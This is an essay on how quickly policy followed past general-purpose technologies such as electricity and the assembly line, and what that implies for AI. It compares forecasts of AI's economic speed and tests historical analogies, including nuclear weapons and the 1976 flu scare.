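The assembly line could spread quickly within Ford because much of the technology it needed already existed. Slaughterhouses had used conveyors for years, as Ford's *The Moving Assembly Line and the Five-Dollar Workday* (2020) acknowledges, and Highland Park already had both group drive and unit drive. Other manufacturers adopted Ford's methods during the 1920s, partly because Ford was willing to explain them. The line was therefore partly a result of electrification, and some of the productivity gains of the 1920s came from both.

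Workers disliked the line. Ford's *The $5 Work Day* (2013) gives a turnover rate of 378%, so the company had to hire nearly four people a year to keep one job filled. In January 1914 Ford announced pay of $5 a day and cut the working day from nine hours to eight. *Henry Ford's $5-a-Day Revolution*, a company history, says that this more than doubled the average autoworker's wage, so with the shorter day, hourly pay rose at least 2.25-fold. Not everybody qualified for the $5, about half of which was a share of profits. Ford sent investigators to workers' homes to check that they lived in ways the company approved of.

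Ford responded to the turnover in about three months, while Congress didn't pass a lasting national law on minimum wages and overtime until 1938. Ford could act quickly because the turnover was costing it money. Companies had much less reason to fix problems that harmed other people, such as injuries to workers who could rarely win compensation in court.

### When the laws came

The length of the policy lag depends on the starting date. The table counts from 1882, when Pearl Street Station opened, and from 1919, by which time electric motors supplied just over half of factory power.

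| Year | Policy | Years from 1882 | Years from 1919 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1907 | Georgia, New York and Wisconsin set up commissions to regulate utilities | 25 | 12 before |
| 1911 | Wisconsin starts the first lasting state scheme of workers' compensation, which pays injured workers without a lawsuit | 29 | 8 before |
| 1935 | National Labor Relations Act protects workers' right to form unions and bargain | 53 | 16 after |
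| 1935 | Social Security Act creates old-age pensions and supports unemployment insurance | 53 | 16 after |
| 1935 | Public Utility Holding Company Act restricts the companies that controlled electric utilities | 53 | 16 after |
| 1936 | Rural Electrification Act funds lines to farms, continuing a programme from 1935 | 54 | 17 after |
| 1938 | Fair Labor Standards Act sets a minimum wage, overtime pay and limits on child labour | 56 | 19 after |

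The natural starting date for mass production is 1913. The law on unions came 22 years later and the law on wages and hours 25 years later.

The state commissions that regulated electricity prices and service are the clearest example of early policy. When the first three states created them in 1907, about 8% of homes had electricity and less than a quarter of factory power was electric. More than twenty states soon followed, before most Americans had become customers.

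Farms got electricity much later than cities. In 1932 more than 80% of city homes had it but only 11% of farm homes did, because utilities saw little profit in running lines to scattered houses. After the federal government began lending money for rural lines, the share of farm homes with electricity rose to 35% by the end of 1941 and almost 80% by 1950. People knew that farms lacked power, so a better forecast in 1910 might not have got them connected any sooner.

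### Did the reforms adapt society to the technology?

OpenAI presents both reform periods as responses to these technologies, but the dates don't fit the Progressive Era well. Historians usually end it around 1920, and most of its reforms came before the moving assembly line or the electric factory could have had much effect. Its reformers were responding mainly to steam power, railways, steel mills and very large companies. The utility commissions did respond to electricity, but they regulated a young industry.

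The New Deal came after the technologies, but that doesn't show they caused it. Germany introduced compulsory accident insurance in 1884 and old-age pensions in 1889, when it had hardly any electric power. Its chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, wanted to weaken the socialist movement. The United States adopted national old-age pensions 46 years after Germany. American industry was nowhere near 46 years behind German industry, so politics must explain most of the delay.

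Events within the United States suggest the same thing. The electric factory and the assembly line spread fastest during the 1920s, when union membership fell from about 5 million to about 3.5 million and Congress passed few new protections for workers. By 1933, during the Depression, about a quarter of the workforce was unemployed, and the elections of 1932 and 1934 gave Democrats large majorities in Congress. In 1934 strikers shut down the port of San Francisco and much of Minneapolis. Congress passed the law on unions in 1935.

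Courts delayed some reforms that legislators had already passed. In 1916 Congress banned the sale across state lines of goods made by children, but the Supreme Court struck the law down in 1918. Congress had already recognised the problem by 1916, so slow recognition explains little of the 22-year delay before a lasting federal law passed in 1938.

Some New Deal laws responded to technology more directly than others. Rural electrification and the holding company law both dealt with electricity, since by the late 1920s the sixteen largest holding companies controlled more than three quarters of the country's power generation. Mass production contributed less directly to the labour laws, by bringing thousands of workers with similar jobs and complaints into the same factory. Social Security was mainly a response to the Depression, but it also reflected a long shift from farms to wage work,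 which left more old people without an income when they stopped working.

OpenAI is right that democracies eventually built institutions suited to an industrial economy. But its short account leaves out the Depression, the strikes and the elections, and without them it is hard to explain why the main laws passed in 1935 rather than 1925.

### Was the New Deal a good precedent?

In *No "New Deal" for OpenAI*, Will Manidis (2026) objects to OpenAI's use of the New Deal as a precedent. He works in AI and supports its development, but he thinks OpenAI has misunderstood what produced the New Deal. He describes it as a settlement that organised workers forced on employers after decades of violence. His examples include the shooting of unarmed miners at Lattimer, Pennsylvania, in 1897, and the Triangle factory fire of 1911, which killed 146 garment workers behind locked exits. He argues that OpenAI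 would have been a target of that movement and can't expect to reach the same result through workshops and research grants.

Manidis is right that the labour laws depended on workers having power. But some of the New Deal's designers did sit down with industrialists to ask what the social contract should look like, although he writes that they did not. The advisory council on the Social Security Act included Gerard Swope, president of General Electric, and Walter Teagle, president of Standard Oil of New Jersey. Historians disagree about how much influence these industrialists had. Many employers had also supported workers' compensation, because it replaced unpredictable lawsuits with a steady insurance cost. The economic historians Price Fishback and Shawn Kantor found that employers, workers and insurers all expected to gain from it.

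Violence doesn't explain the timing very well either. Lattimer, the Triangle fire and an armed miners' uprising at Blair Mountain in 1921 all came long before the law on unions, and police killed ten people during a steel strike in Chicago two years after it. Conflict may have been necessary, but national law also required the elections of the 1930s.

Manidis also claims that American companies have never voluntarily shared their productivity gains. Ford's five-dollar day seems only a partial counterexample, because the company raised pay when its workers kept leaving. That pressure would not help workers whose employers were happy to see them go, which is what many people fear AI will bring about.

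The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank, objects instead that the reforms themselves did harm. In CEI's *Welcome to the Machine*, Clyde Wayne Crews writes that the reforms entrenched bureaucracy, distorted markets and left costs that persist in a $7 trillion federal budget. He thinks regulators kept industries such as power and communications apart and made them rigid, at a cost of "untold billions" in lost wealth. He also doubts OpenAI's proposal for extra benefits that shrink once a disruption has passed, asking how often government programmes phase out.

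The New Deal's two best-known job programmes, the Civilian Conservation Corps and the Works Progress Administration, did end, in 1942 and 1943, when the war had created plenty of jobs. The holding company law fits Crews's complaint better, since Congress didn't repeal it until 2005.

Crews does not estimate the overall harm, and the evidence differs by policy. His strongest example may be the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, which Congress passed within about a month of its introduction. It let companies in an industry agree on prices if they also raised wages. The Supreme Court struck it down in 1935, but later labour policy partly continued its approach. The economists Harold Cole and Lee Ohanian estimated in 2004 that this approach explained about 60% of the gap between output in the late 1930s and its earlier trend. Gauti Eggertsson argued in 2012 that the law had instead helped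 recovery by stopping prices from falling.

Rural electrification has a better record. Carl Kitchens and Price Fishback (2015) found that the federal loans raised crop output and helped support farmland values. The state utility commissions were set up early, but it's less clear that they worked. In 1962, George Stigler and Claire Friedland compared regulated and unregulated states and found no clear effect on electricity prices, although economists have since questioned their statistics.

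### Engels' pause

American industrial workers mostly shared in the gains of the 1920s because their wages had risen sharply. British workers seem to have fared much worse in the early Industrial Revolution. In 2009 the economic historian Robert Allen named this period "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845.

Allen compared output per worker with real wages, which are wages adjusted for the cost of living:

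| Period | Growth in output per worker | Growth in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

Between 1780 and 1840, wages rose 12% while output per worker rose 46%, so the ratio of wages to output per worker fell to about 77% of its 1780 level. Someone who started work in 1780 could have spent a whole career in a growing economy and gained very little from it.

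Allen attributes the pause to a shortage of capital. New machinery made capital more valuable, but most people had no money to save. The profit rate rose, and factory owners reinvested their profits until there was enough capital per worker for wages to rise along with productivity. On this account, the pause would have ended without new laws, although laws might have made it less painful.

Historians disagree about how long the pause lasted and whether it happened at all. Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson estimated in 1983 that real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. Charles Feinstein, whose wage figures Allen used, found in 1998 that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s. Gregory Clark's 2005 series for building workers shows faster growth than Feinstein's. Much of the disagreement is over prices, because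 food, rent and clothing prices changed differently and there are few records of what families bought.

The cause of Engels' pause is also in dispute. England's population roughly doubled between 1780 and 1840, which would tend to hold wages down. Britain was at war with France for more than twenty years of that period, and tariffs on imported grain kept bread expensive until 1846. If these factors mattered more than machinery, the pause is weaker evidence of how new technology affects workers.

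British policy was slow to help workers. Richard Arkwright opened his first water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in 1771, but Parliament didn't pass a factory law with proper inspectors until 1833. It restricted workers much earlier, with laws in 1799 and 1800 that banned them from combining to demand higher pay. Those laws stayed in force until 1824. Early policy can favour whoever has influence at the time, and few British workers could vote.

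### Was there plenty of time, or was policy too late?

People can draw opposite lessons from this history. One is that change was slow enough for governments to watch and learn. Electricity took 37 years to supply half of factory power, and nobody in 1882 could have written a sensible law about unit drive or the assembly line. The other is that policy came decades late. Farm families went without electricity long after city families had it, and children worked in factories for two decades after Congress first tried to stop them.

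Technology changed the economy slowly, and the main national laws took even longer. The difference between the two speeds is what matters for policy. Electricity went from 5% to 53% of factory power between 1899 and 1919. If a reform had started in 1899 and taken 22 years, as the federal limits on child labour did, it would have taken effect two years after electricity passed the halfway mark. If electricity had made the same advance in five years, the reform would have come 17 years after it. So the slow pace of electrification is reassuring only if the next technology spreads about as slowly. Whether AI will do so depends partly on how much firms have to rebuild to use it.

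In the United States, laws seem to have been late more because of opposition than ignorance, particularly on child labour and unions. If legislators had mainly failed to understand what was coming, forecasts would have helped, and the lesson for governments today would be to start drafting. An early warning would have achieved less where legislators understood the problem but lacked the votes or were stopped by the courts. Advocates of early policy on superintelligence should therefore use some of the time gained by starting early to win support for it and check that it would survive a legal challenge.

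The case for starting early also depends on how much of the harm from waiting people could later repair, and is much stronger for harm they can't. Rural electrification came late but made up most of the lost ground in about fifteen years. Nobody could make up the loss to the workers who died in the Triangle fire or, if Allen's figures are right, to a generation of British workers.

Historians could also compare places that acted early with similar places that waited. American states adopted utility commissions and workers' compensation in different years, which is close to an experiment. Waiting did harm if the early states did better in the years before the others caught up, but it had some merit if they did no better or locked themselves into bad rules. Stigler and Friedland's study of electricity prices is one such comparison, but it doesn't cover deaths, injuries or how long people waited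 for a connection.

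## Will AI change the economy faster than electricity did?

People have taken up AI much faster than they took up electricity, but AI has so far made little difference to the economy as a whole. Electric motors took 37 years to supply half of factory power, largely because owners got little out of the motors until they rebuilt their factories. How quickly AI changes the economy depends on how much similar rebuilding it requires and how much of that work AI can do itself.

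### The case for slow change

The best-known case for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They also call electricity and the internet "normal" technologies, so the term doesn't mean that AI's effects will be minor.

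*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) separates invention, innovation and adoption, which people often treat as one step. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into a product. The paper splits adoption, which follows, into two parts: users learn to work with the product, and organisations and laws change to suit it.

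For a law firm to use AI to read contracts, researchers first have to build a capable model, and a company has to sell a tool based on it. Lawyers then have to learn which of the tool's answers to check. The firm may also have to stop charging by the hour, because the tool reduces the hours worked, and a court may have to decide who pays when the tool misses a clause. Better models speed up the research and product development, and perhaps the lawyers' learning, but they do little to speed up the changes to billing and liability. Narayanan and Kapoor cite air traffic control as an example of how long such changes can take, since it still uses mid-20th-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious.

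They apply the argument even to AI that improves itself, because many of the limits on what AI can do lie outside the AI. But they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI does become able to improve itself.

They have since come to expect more of the technology. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, and call advanced AI transformative. They still think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast AI changes the economy, so this year's mathematical proofs don't refute them. Large, well-established firms reorganising around AI within months would be much better evidence against their view.

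One serious objection is that AI can help with its own adoption. It can rewrite the old software that often holds a company back, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign the factory around it. Genewein and colleagues cite a case in which AI translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. An AI that could do a whole remote job might need even less preparation, since it could use the email and software its employer already has. New firms could also start without old habits to change.

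This objection is strong for software companies but weaker for hospitals. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* lists obstacles that would remain even if models improved themselves, including court cases, regulation, legal compliance and political opposition. AI can draft the documents for these, but other people still have to agree to them.

### Why a few slow steps matter so much

A formula from computer science shows how much the slow steps matter. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made the argument behind it in 1967, about programs that run partly on many processors at once. Suppose that a share *s* of a process becomes *k* times as fast and the rest stays the same. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of:

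$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+\frac{s}{k}}$$

The denominator is the new duration as a fraction of the old one. The part AI doesn't affect still takes 1 − *s*, and the accelerated part shrinks from *s* to *s*/*k*. If AI makes 90% of a process 100 times as fast, the new duration is 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109, so the whole process is only about 9 times as fast.

| Share accelerated | That share becomes 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instant |
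|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The last column shows the maximum possible speedup. Once AI has made 90% of a process 100 times as fast, making that part infinitely fast adds little, but extending the same speed to 99% of the process multiplies the overall speedup by more than five. Superintelligence could therefore make less difference than a less capable system that handled more of the steps.

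Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example of a bottleneck. Suppose a new drug takes four years to discover and six years to test. If AI made discovery 100 times as fast, the drug would take about six years and two weeks instead of ten years. Doing much better would require shorter trials. Kapoor and colleagues think people who point to bottlenecks too often stop there, when they should ask, for instance, what prevents drugs from being tested by computer simulation.

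Escaping the limit across the economy would mean automating or removing the work that remains once AI does the desk work. Much of this is physical, such as building, repairing and running experiments, and would require capable robots as well as software. Some of it is waiting. For example, doctors need five years of results to learn whether a drug prevents strokes over five years, and only a trustworthy simulation or an earlier warning sign could replace that wait. The rest consists of decisions that law or custom reserves for people, such as approving a power station or convicting a defendant. AI may become able to make these decisions long before people allow it to.

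The formula also assumes that the steps stay the same, but people can rearrange them, and a slow step can produce more without going any faster. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so if AI picked better candidates and only eight in ten failed, the same trials would produce twice as many drugs. The slow steps can also get slower. If everyone can write a legal brief in a minute, courts will have more briefs to read. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such arms races in law and in science, where competition is so strong that higher productivity may produce little that society values.

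### A century of technology in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought think AI is likely to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They start from the amount of thinking that goes into research. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The number of AI systems that companies can run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year, because running them gets about 10 times cheaper and the available computing power grows 2.5-fold.

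Human effort hides this growth until shortly before AI overtakes it. Suppose that human researchers do 100 units of work and AI does 1:

| Year | Human work | AI work | Growth in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | |
| 1 | 104 | 25 | 28% |
| 2 | 108 | 625 | nearly sixfold |
| 3 | 112 | 15,625 | more than twentyfold |

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect limits on power, chips and data to slow the growth of effective compute from more than tenfold a year to about fivefold a year on average over the decade. They also expect uneven progress, fastest in fields like mathematics and computational biology and slower where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development.

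However, more research effort doesn't always bring proportionally more progress. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Part of a 25-fold increase in effort could likewise go toward offsetting the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Compressing a century of progress into a decade also requires a tenfold speedup, which is impossible under the formula if more than a tenth of the process keeps its old pace. Even if researchers invented a century's worth of technology by 2040, they would have completed only the first of Narayanan and Kapoor's steps.

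Both sides agree that people and institutions won't speed up much. Narayanan and Kapoor think this will hold the technology back. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that the technology will advance quickly anyway and people will have to make decisions too fast. They compare this to a century in which technology advanced normally but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Both could be right, since a hospital can wait until it is ready to use a new treatment, but a government has to face a new weapon once another country has built it.

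### Cheap thinking

Genewein and colleagues make a more modest case, which doesn't require AI to get any smarter. They expect "cognitive industrialization", in which today's AI abilities become a cheap commodity, as machine-made cloth did.

By one estimate, better hardware and algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed AI task at least fourfold each year. At a fourfold rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 after six years, about $15,000 after eight, and just under $1,000 after ten. Prices have fallen faster since 2023, by between fivefold and thirteenfold a year depending on the study, though some of that comes from competition between companies. If the trend holds, someone with a modest budget could eventually afford the kind of computation used this year to prove new theorems or find nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system.

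The paper lists several reasons why costs might fall more slowly. The most useful work may need newer and larger models, and companies may use much of the additional computing power for their own research. In a contest such as cyberdefence, cheaper AI could make both sides buy more of it, so neither would save money. Some tasks would also still need people, and those tasks would become the bottlenecks.

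A further objection is that cheaper power alone saved factories very little, because energy was a small part of their costs. Likewise, a firm that spends 5% of its budget on tasks AI can do will save at most 5% by automating them, even if AI becomes free. But mental work is a far larger share of costs than power ever was, since wages make up more than half of national income in rich countries and much of that pays for mental work. The objection is therefore strong while AI can do only scattered tasks, and much weaker once it can do whole jobs without supervision.

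### Clark's lecture to the IMF

On 17 October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told economists and officials at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok that the singularity had begun. He meant a period in which AI speeds up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up. He printed the speech in his newsletter, *Import AI 477* (Clark 2026). He expects all of science to accelerate in the coming years, after half a century in which countries hired ever more researchers and each achieved less.

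His evidence included AI solutions to old mathematical problems, viruses that researchers designed with AI, largely AI-designed drugs in trials, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment remotely. He emphasized that the same kind of model does most of this work, so improving that model could help many fields at once. No earlier research tool was quite as general.

He also said that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. METR's study suggested that AI was making progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast. The bottleneck formula would give that result if coding had been 46% of the work and had become ten times as fast while nothing else changed. The 46% is only an illustration, because producing more code isn't the same as coding faster. Still, a tenfold gain in the most automated task, at a company with every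 reason to use AI well, has produced a far smaller gain overall.

Clark's best examples are also mostly in mathematics and software, where a computer can check the answer. When Kapoor and colleagues asked AI agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. The drugs Clark mentioned still have to finish their trials. He may well be right that science is speeding up, but these examples don't show how soon the economy will.

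### Have growth rates jumped before?

The economist Robin Hanson looks at a much longer history. In work he began publishing around 2000, he divided the past into periods, each with a roughly steady growth rate, and estimated how long the world economy took to double in each:

| Period | Approximate doubling time | Speedup over the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 225,000 years | |
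| Farming | 900 years | 250 times |
| Industry | 15 years | 60 times |

If another jump of the same size followed, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson thought the most likely cause was software copies of human brains, not AI of the present kind, but his argument from the pattern doesn't depend on the cause. The faster growth would come from labour, because if people can manufacture workers, the workforce can grow faster than humans can raise children.

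Hanson's pattern is useful evidence that growth of 2 or 3% a year is not fixed. It is a weak forecast, because it rests on two jumps, and nobody measured the size of the economy before either of them. Estimates for prehistory are mostly guesses about population. Other researchers see one gradual acceleration in the same figures, and world growth has been slower since the 1970s than in the decades before.

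The rate is also hard to reconcile with physical bottlenecks. Builders normally wait 28 days for concrete to reach its rated strength. An economy that doubled in that time would need either very different construction methods or growth almost entirely in software.

### How quickly are people adopting AI?

In 2024 the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed Americans about generative AI and compared the results with older surveys about computers and the internet. The electricity figure here is the one for American homes:

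| Technology | Starting point | Share using it |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | First commercial central station, 1882 | 35% of homes after 38 years |
| Personal computer | IBM PC, 1981 | 20% of adults after 3 years |
| Internet | Opening to commercial traffic, 1995 | 20% of adults after 2 years |
| Generative AI | ChatGPT, 2022 | About 40% of adults after 2 years |

Vale (2026), in *AI Adoption Is Outpacing the Internet*, reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index, a yearly collection of data on AI, also shows that people adopted AI faster than computers or the internet. ChatGPT could spread faster than electricity because it needed only a phone or computer that people already had, while electricity needed wires to every house. This difference doesn't invalidate the comparison, but easy access removes only the first obstacle to changing the economy.

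Having access to AI, or trying it once, is also very different from using it a lot. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan notes that 40% of adults use generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. If AI makes people 25% more productive in those hours, it raises the productivity of the whole workforce by 0.125 to 0.875%. Even so, electric motors took between seven and seventeen years to supply a comparable share of factory power, so by this rough measure AI was still several times faster. The survey behind the AI usage figures is also now two years old.

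As another example of slow adoption, Narayanan and Kapoor note that almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose one on a given day. Even among paying users the figure was under 7%, according to O'Reilly. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began choosing the model for its users, and within days Altman reported that daily use of reasoning models had risen to 7% of free users and 24% of paying ones. This barrier fell quickly because users had only needed to pick a different model from a menu, but the barriers in hospitals and courts are harder to remove.

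Companies' returns from AI are uneven. *AI Adoption tells Two separate Stories* reports a survey by the consultancy PwC of 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries. Thirty per cent said that AI had increased their revenue in the past year and 26% that it had cut their costs, but 56% reported neither. In another survey of 750 executives, summarised by Best Practice AI (2026), more than half of the firms had invested in AI. Labour productivity had risen, most of all in finance and highly skilled services, but the measured gains were smaller than executives perceived. The programmers in METR's earlier experiment similarly overestimated how much AI helped them.

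National statistics still look ordinary. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, cited the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that American growth was about average and unemployment was below 5%. AI may be affecting young workers, however. One American study found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 13% relative to others. A Danish study found a similar fall but no strong link to whether a worker's own employer had adopted AI, so the fall may have another cause.

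A sudden change is still possible. Electric motors rose from 5% to 25% of factory power in the ten years after 1899, but output per worker in 1899 showed little sign that this was coming. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) suggests watching whether labour markets, schools and the law adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months, and so far the pace seems closer to years.

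Slow adoption also gives little protection against attacks. As Kapoor and Narayanan point out, someone who uses AI to break into a computer doesn't have to reorganise a company first. The harm from misuse could therefore arrive long before most of the economic benefits.

### What economists forecast

The most direct evidence on what experts expect comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper that the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published in March 2026. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, employees of leading AI companies, AI policy researchers at American think tanks, superforecasters and the general public. The economists included specialists in AI and faculty from the top 100 departments.

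Respondents first forecast the American economy with all possibilities taken into account, then under three scenarios in which AI progress by 2030 is slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It finishes years of research in months or days, outperforms every freelance programmer and paralegal, and can write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. Robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today. The researchers reminded respondents that regulation and other obstacles might delay the use of AI.

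The average economist gave a 61.4% chance of either this scenario or a "moderate" one, in which AI can do nearly all freelance programming jobs that take a person five days. Yet the median forecast in every group was economic growth of 2.5% a year, compared with official and private forecasts of about 2% or less. Economists' explanations for the small difference included slow adoption, an ageing population and the history of earlier general-purpose technologies.

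Even in the rapid scenario, economists expected growth of 3.5% a year by 2050, and experts as a whole expected about 4%. At 3.5%, the economy doubles in about 20 years, which is slower than Hanson's estimate for the industrial era as a whole and far slower than his estimate for the next period. The share of adults who have a job or are looking for one would fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. AI would cause about half of that fall, equivalent to roughly 10 million lost jobs. The richest tenth of households would hold 80% of wealth. These are large changes, but the United States has seen similar levels of all three before.

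These forecasts may not fit the scenario. If machines can do most mental and physical work as cheaply as people can, growth of 3.5% means that the remaining bottlenecks hold back almost everything for twenty years. That could happen, because as automated goods get cheaper, people spend more of their income on what is still scarce, such as land or care from another person, so the slow parts make up a growing share of the economy. But respondents may also have stayed close to familiar numbers because nobody has lived through anything else. Estimates from other economists' models, which Karger and colleagues review, range from an extra 0.07 percentage points of productivity growth a year to total productivity growth of more than 18% a year.

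Karger and colleagues also measured how much of the disagreement among experts' long-run forecasts came from different expectations about AI progress. Most of the disagreement was instead about how AI would affect growth and jobs, given the same progress by 2030.

This matters for the case for early policy because so much of the public argument is about dates. The survey came out before METR's study of Anthropic and this autumn's mathematical results, both of which have made early dates more plausible. But if the experts were right about why they disagree, knowing the date for certain would still leave most of the economic question open. A government could learn more about that question by measuring the slow steps, such as how long a hospital or a planning office takes to change its work once it has a good enough tool.

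## What changes if AI is compared with nuclear weapons, aircraft or a pandemic instead?

A government could justify almost any AI policy on almost any timetable by choosing what to compare AI with. Someone who expects AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, may conclude that governments have time to watch. Other people compare AI to nuclear weapons, aircraft or the coronavirus in February 2020, while opponents of early rules point to the internet and nuclear power. Governments therefore need a way to tell good comparisons from bad ones.

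### How to test a historical comparison

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the usual form of an argument by analogy. Two things are alike in some known respects and one has a further feature, so the other probably has it too. In 1785 Thomas Reid used this form to argue that there might be life on other planets because, like Earth, they orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in some cases have moons. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann found that meperidine, a new compound with a chemical structure like morphine's, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which until then only morphine had done. He guessed that it would also relieve pain, and it did.

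Reid could list more similarities, but Schaumann had the better argument. A drug's structure largely determines what it does in the body, whereas having a moon doesn't obviously cause a planet to have life. The philosopher Mary Hesse explained the difference in 1966 by setting out an analogy in two columns, one for each thing being compared. Similarities link the two columns, and causal connections link the properties within each column. Without those causal connections, a list of similarities proves very little. John Norton's *The Material Theory of Induction* says that bare resemblance "authorizes too many inferences", so Reid could have used the same list to conclude that Mars shared any other feature of Earth.

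Bartha (2020) agrees with Norton that no single formula works for every argument from analogy, but his own theory has two requirements that suit historical comparisons well. The person making the comparison must explain what connected the shared features to the outcome in the old case, and there must be no critical difference that would break that connection in the new one. A technology that resembles AI in many ways is a poor guide if none of those similarities caused the outcome that people want to repeat or avoid.

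Officials often use historical comparisons without checking them. Khong (2021) recounts in *Beware of Munich* that President Lyndon Johnson, while deciding whether to intervene massively in Vietnam, wrote himself a note that giving in would mean "another Munich". At Munich in 1938, Britain's prime minister accepted Hitler's demand for part of Czechoslovakia, and American leaders later took the lesson that aggressors should be confronted early. Khong points out that nobody has proved that a firmer Britain would have stopped Hitler. In an earlier book, *Analogies at War* (1992), he argued that leaders use such comparisons to think as well as to sell decisions they have already made. The historian Ernest May concluded in 1973 that policymakers "ordinarily use history badly", according to History News Network.

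Like Munich, the 1918 flu has been used to argue for acting before it is too late, in a case that May and Richard Neustadt discussed in *Thinking in Time* (1986). In early 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a flu that seemed related to the 1918 strain, which had killed tens of millions of people. President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. More than 40 million people were vaccinated before the government stopped in December, after reports linked the vaccine to a rare paralysing illness, and the pandemic never came. The new virus did resemble the 1918 one, but the 1918 virus killed so many people partly because it spread easily, and nobody had seen the new one spread beyond the base. Neustadt and May advised officials to write down the differences as well as the similarities before relying on a precedent.

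### What comparisons are good for

Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like…*, from the Institute for Law & AI, lists 55 comparisons for AI, including a brain, an alien, a weapon and electricity. He groups them by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, how they use it, or what side effects it has, and notes which policies each one brings to mind. People who think of AI as a strategic asset like nuclear weapons will worry about races between states, while those who think of it as the new electricity will worry about jobs and inequality. Those who see it as a product tend to turn to product-safety law, which can miss risks that arise while a company is still developing a model.

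Maas says a comparison can't really be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. That seems right for a comparison that helps people notice something, but too generous for one that predicts something. If someone predicts AI will take forty years to change the economy because electricity did, and it takes ten, the comparison has failed.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. Critics of such work usually list how the technologies differ. Hatz replies that researchers often don't need them to be alike. Some borrow vocabulary, such as terms from deterrence theory, which can help them describe how AI differs. Some look for warnings in what failed. Others cite the boldest proposals of the 1940s to show that serious people once considered equally ambitious ideas, which makes it easier to discuss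 an international monopoly on AI chips.

Hatz argues well against banning the comparison altogether, but the vocabulary and ambition it provides are not evidence, and a government can't infer from them how much time it has. *A causal approach to analogy*, by the philosopher Pietsch, separates predictive analogies from conceptual ones. The case for early policy on superintelligence depends on predictions about how large the effects will be and whether a given policy will work, so its comparisons have to pass the causal test.

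### Nuclear weapons

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks the nuclear comparison has prevailed over all others. People with opposite aims use it. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to acquire advanced AI before anyone else. ControlAI, the campaign group that published *Superintelligent AI*, wants to prohibit superintelligence, and its slogan puts the extinction risk from AI "on par with nuclear war".

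AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that at the UN Security Council in September, French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot likened the present to the dawn of the atomic age and called for international regulation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected any new global governance structure. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, cite nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as global risks the world has governed before.

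The nuclear case includes a notable early warning. The physicist Leó Szilárd thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, twelve years before the first bomb. To keep the idea secret, he assigned a patent on it to the British navy. After the discovery of fission in 1938, he urged other physicists not to publish their results. A team in Paris published anyway in 1939, though American physicists mostly withheld theirs from 1940. Hatz reports that a 2015 study by Katja Grace judged Szilárd's success limited or ambiguous at best, but the campaign for secrecy probably made physicists more aware of how others might use their research.

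Szilárd, who was right about the physics years before almost everyone else, also helped write a 1939 letter, signed by Albert Einstein, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The letter helped start the American bomb project, and so helped bring about the weapon he feared. Germany never came close to building one, and in July 1945 Szilárd was collecting signatures against using the bomb on Japan unless Japan had first refused public terms of surrender. Advocates of early policy on superintelligence should take this precedent seriously, because a government that believes their forecasts may try to build superintelligence first.

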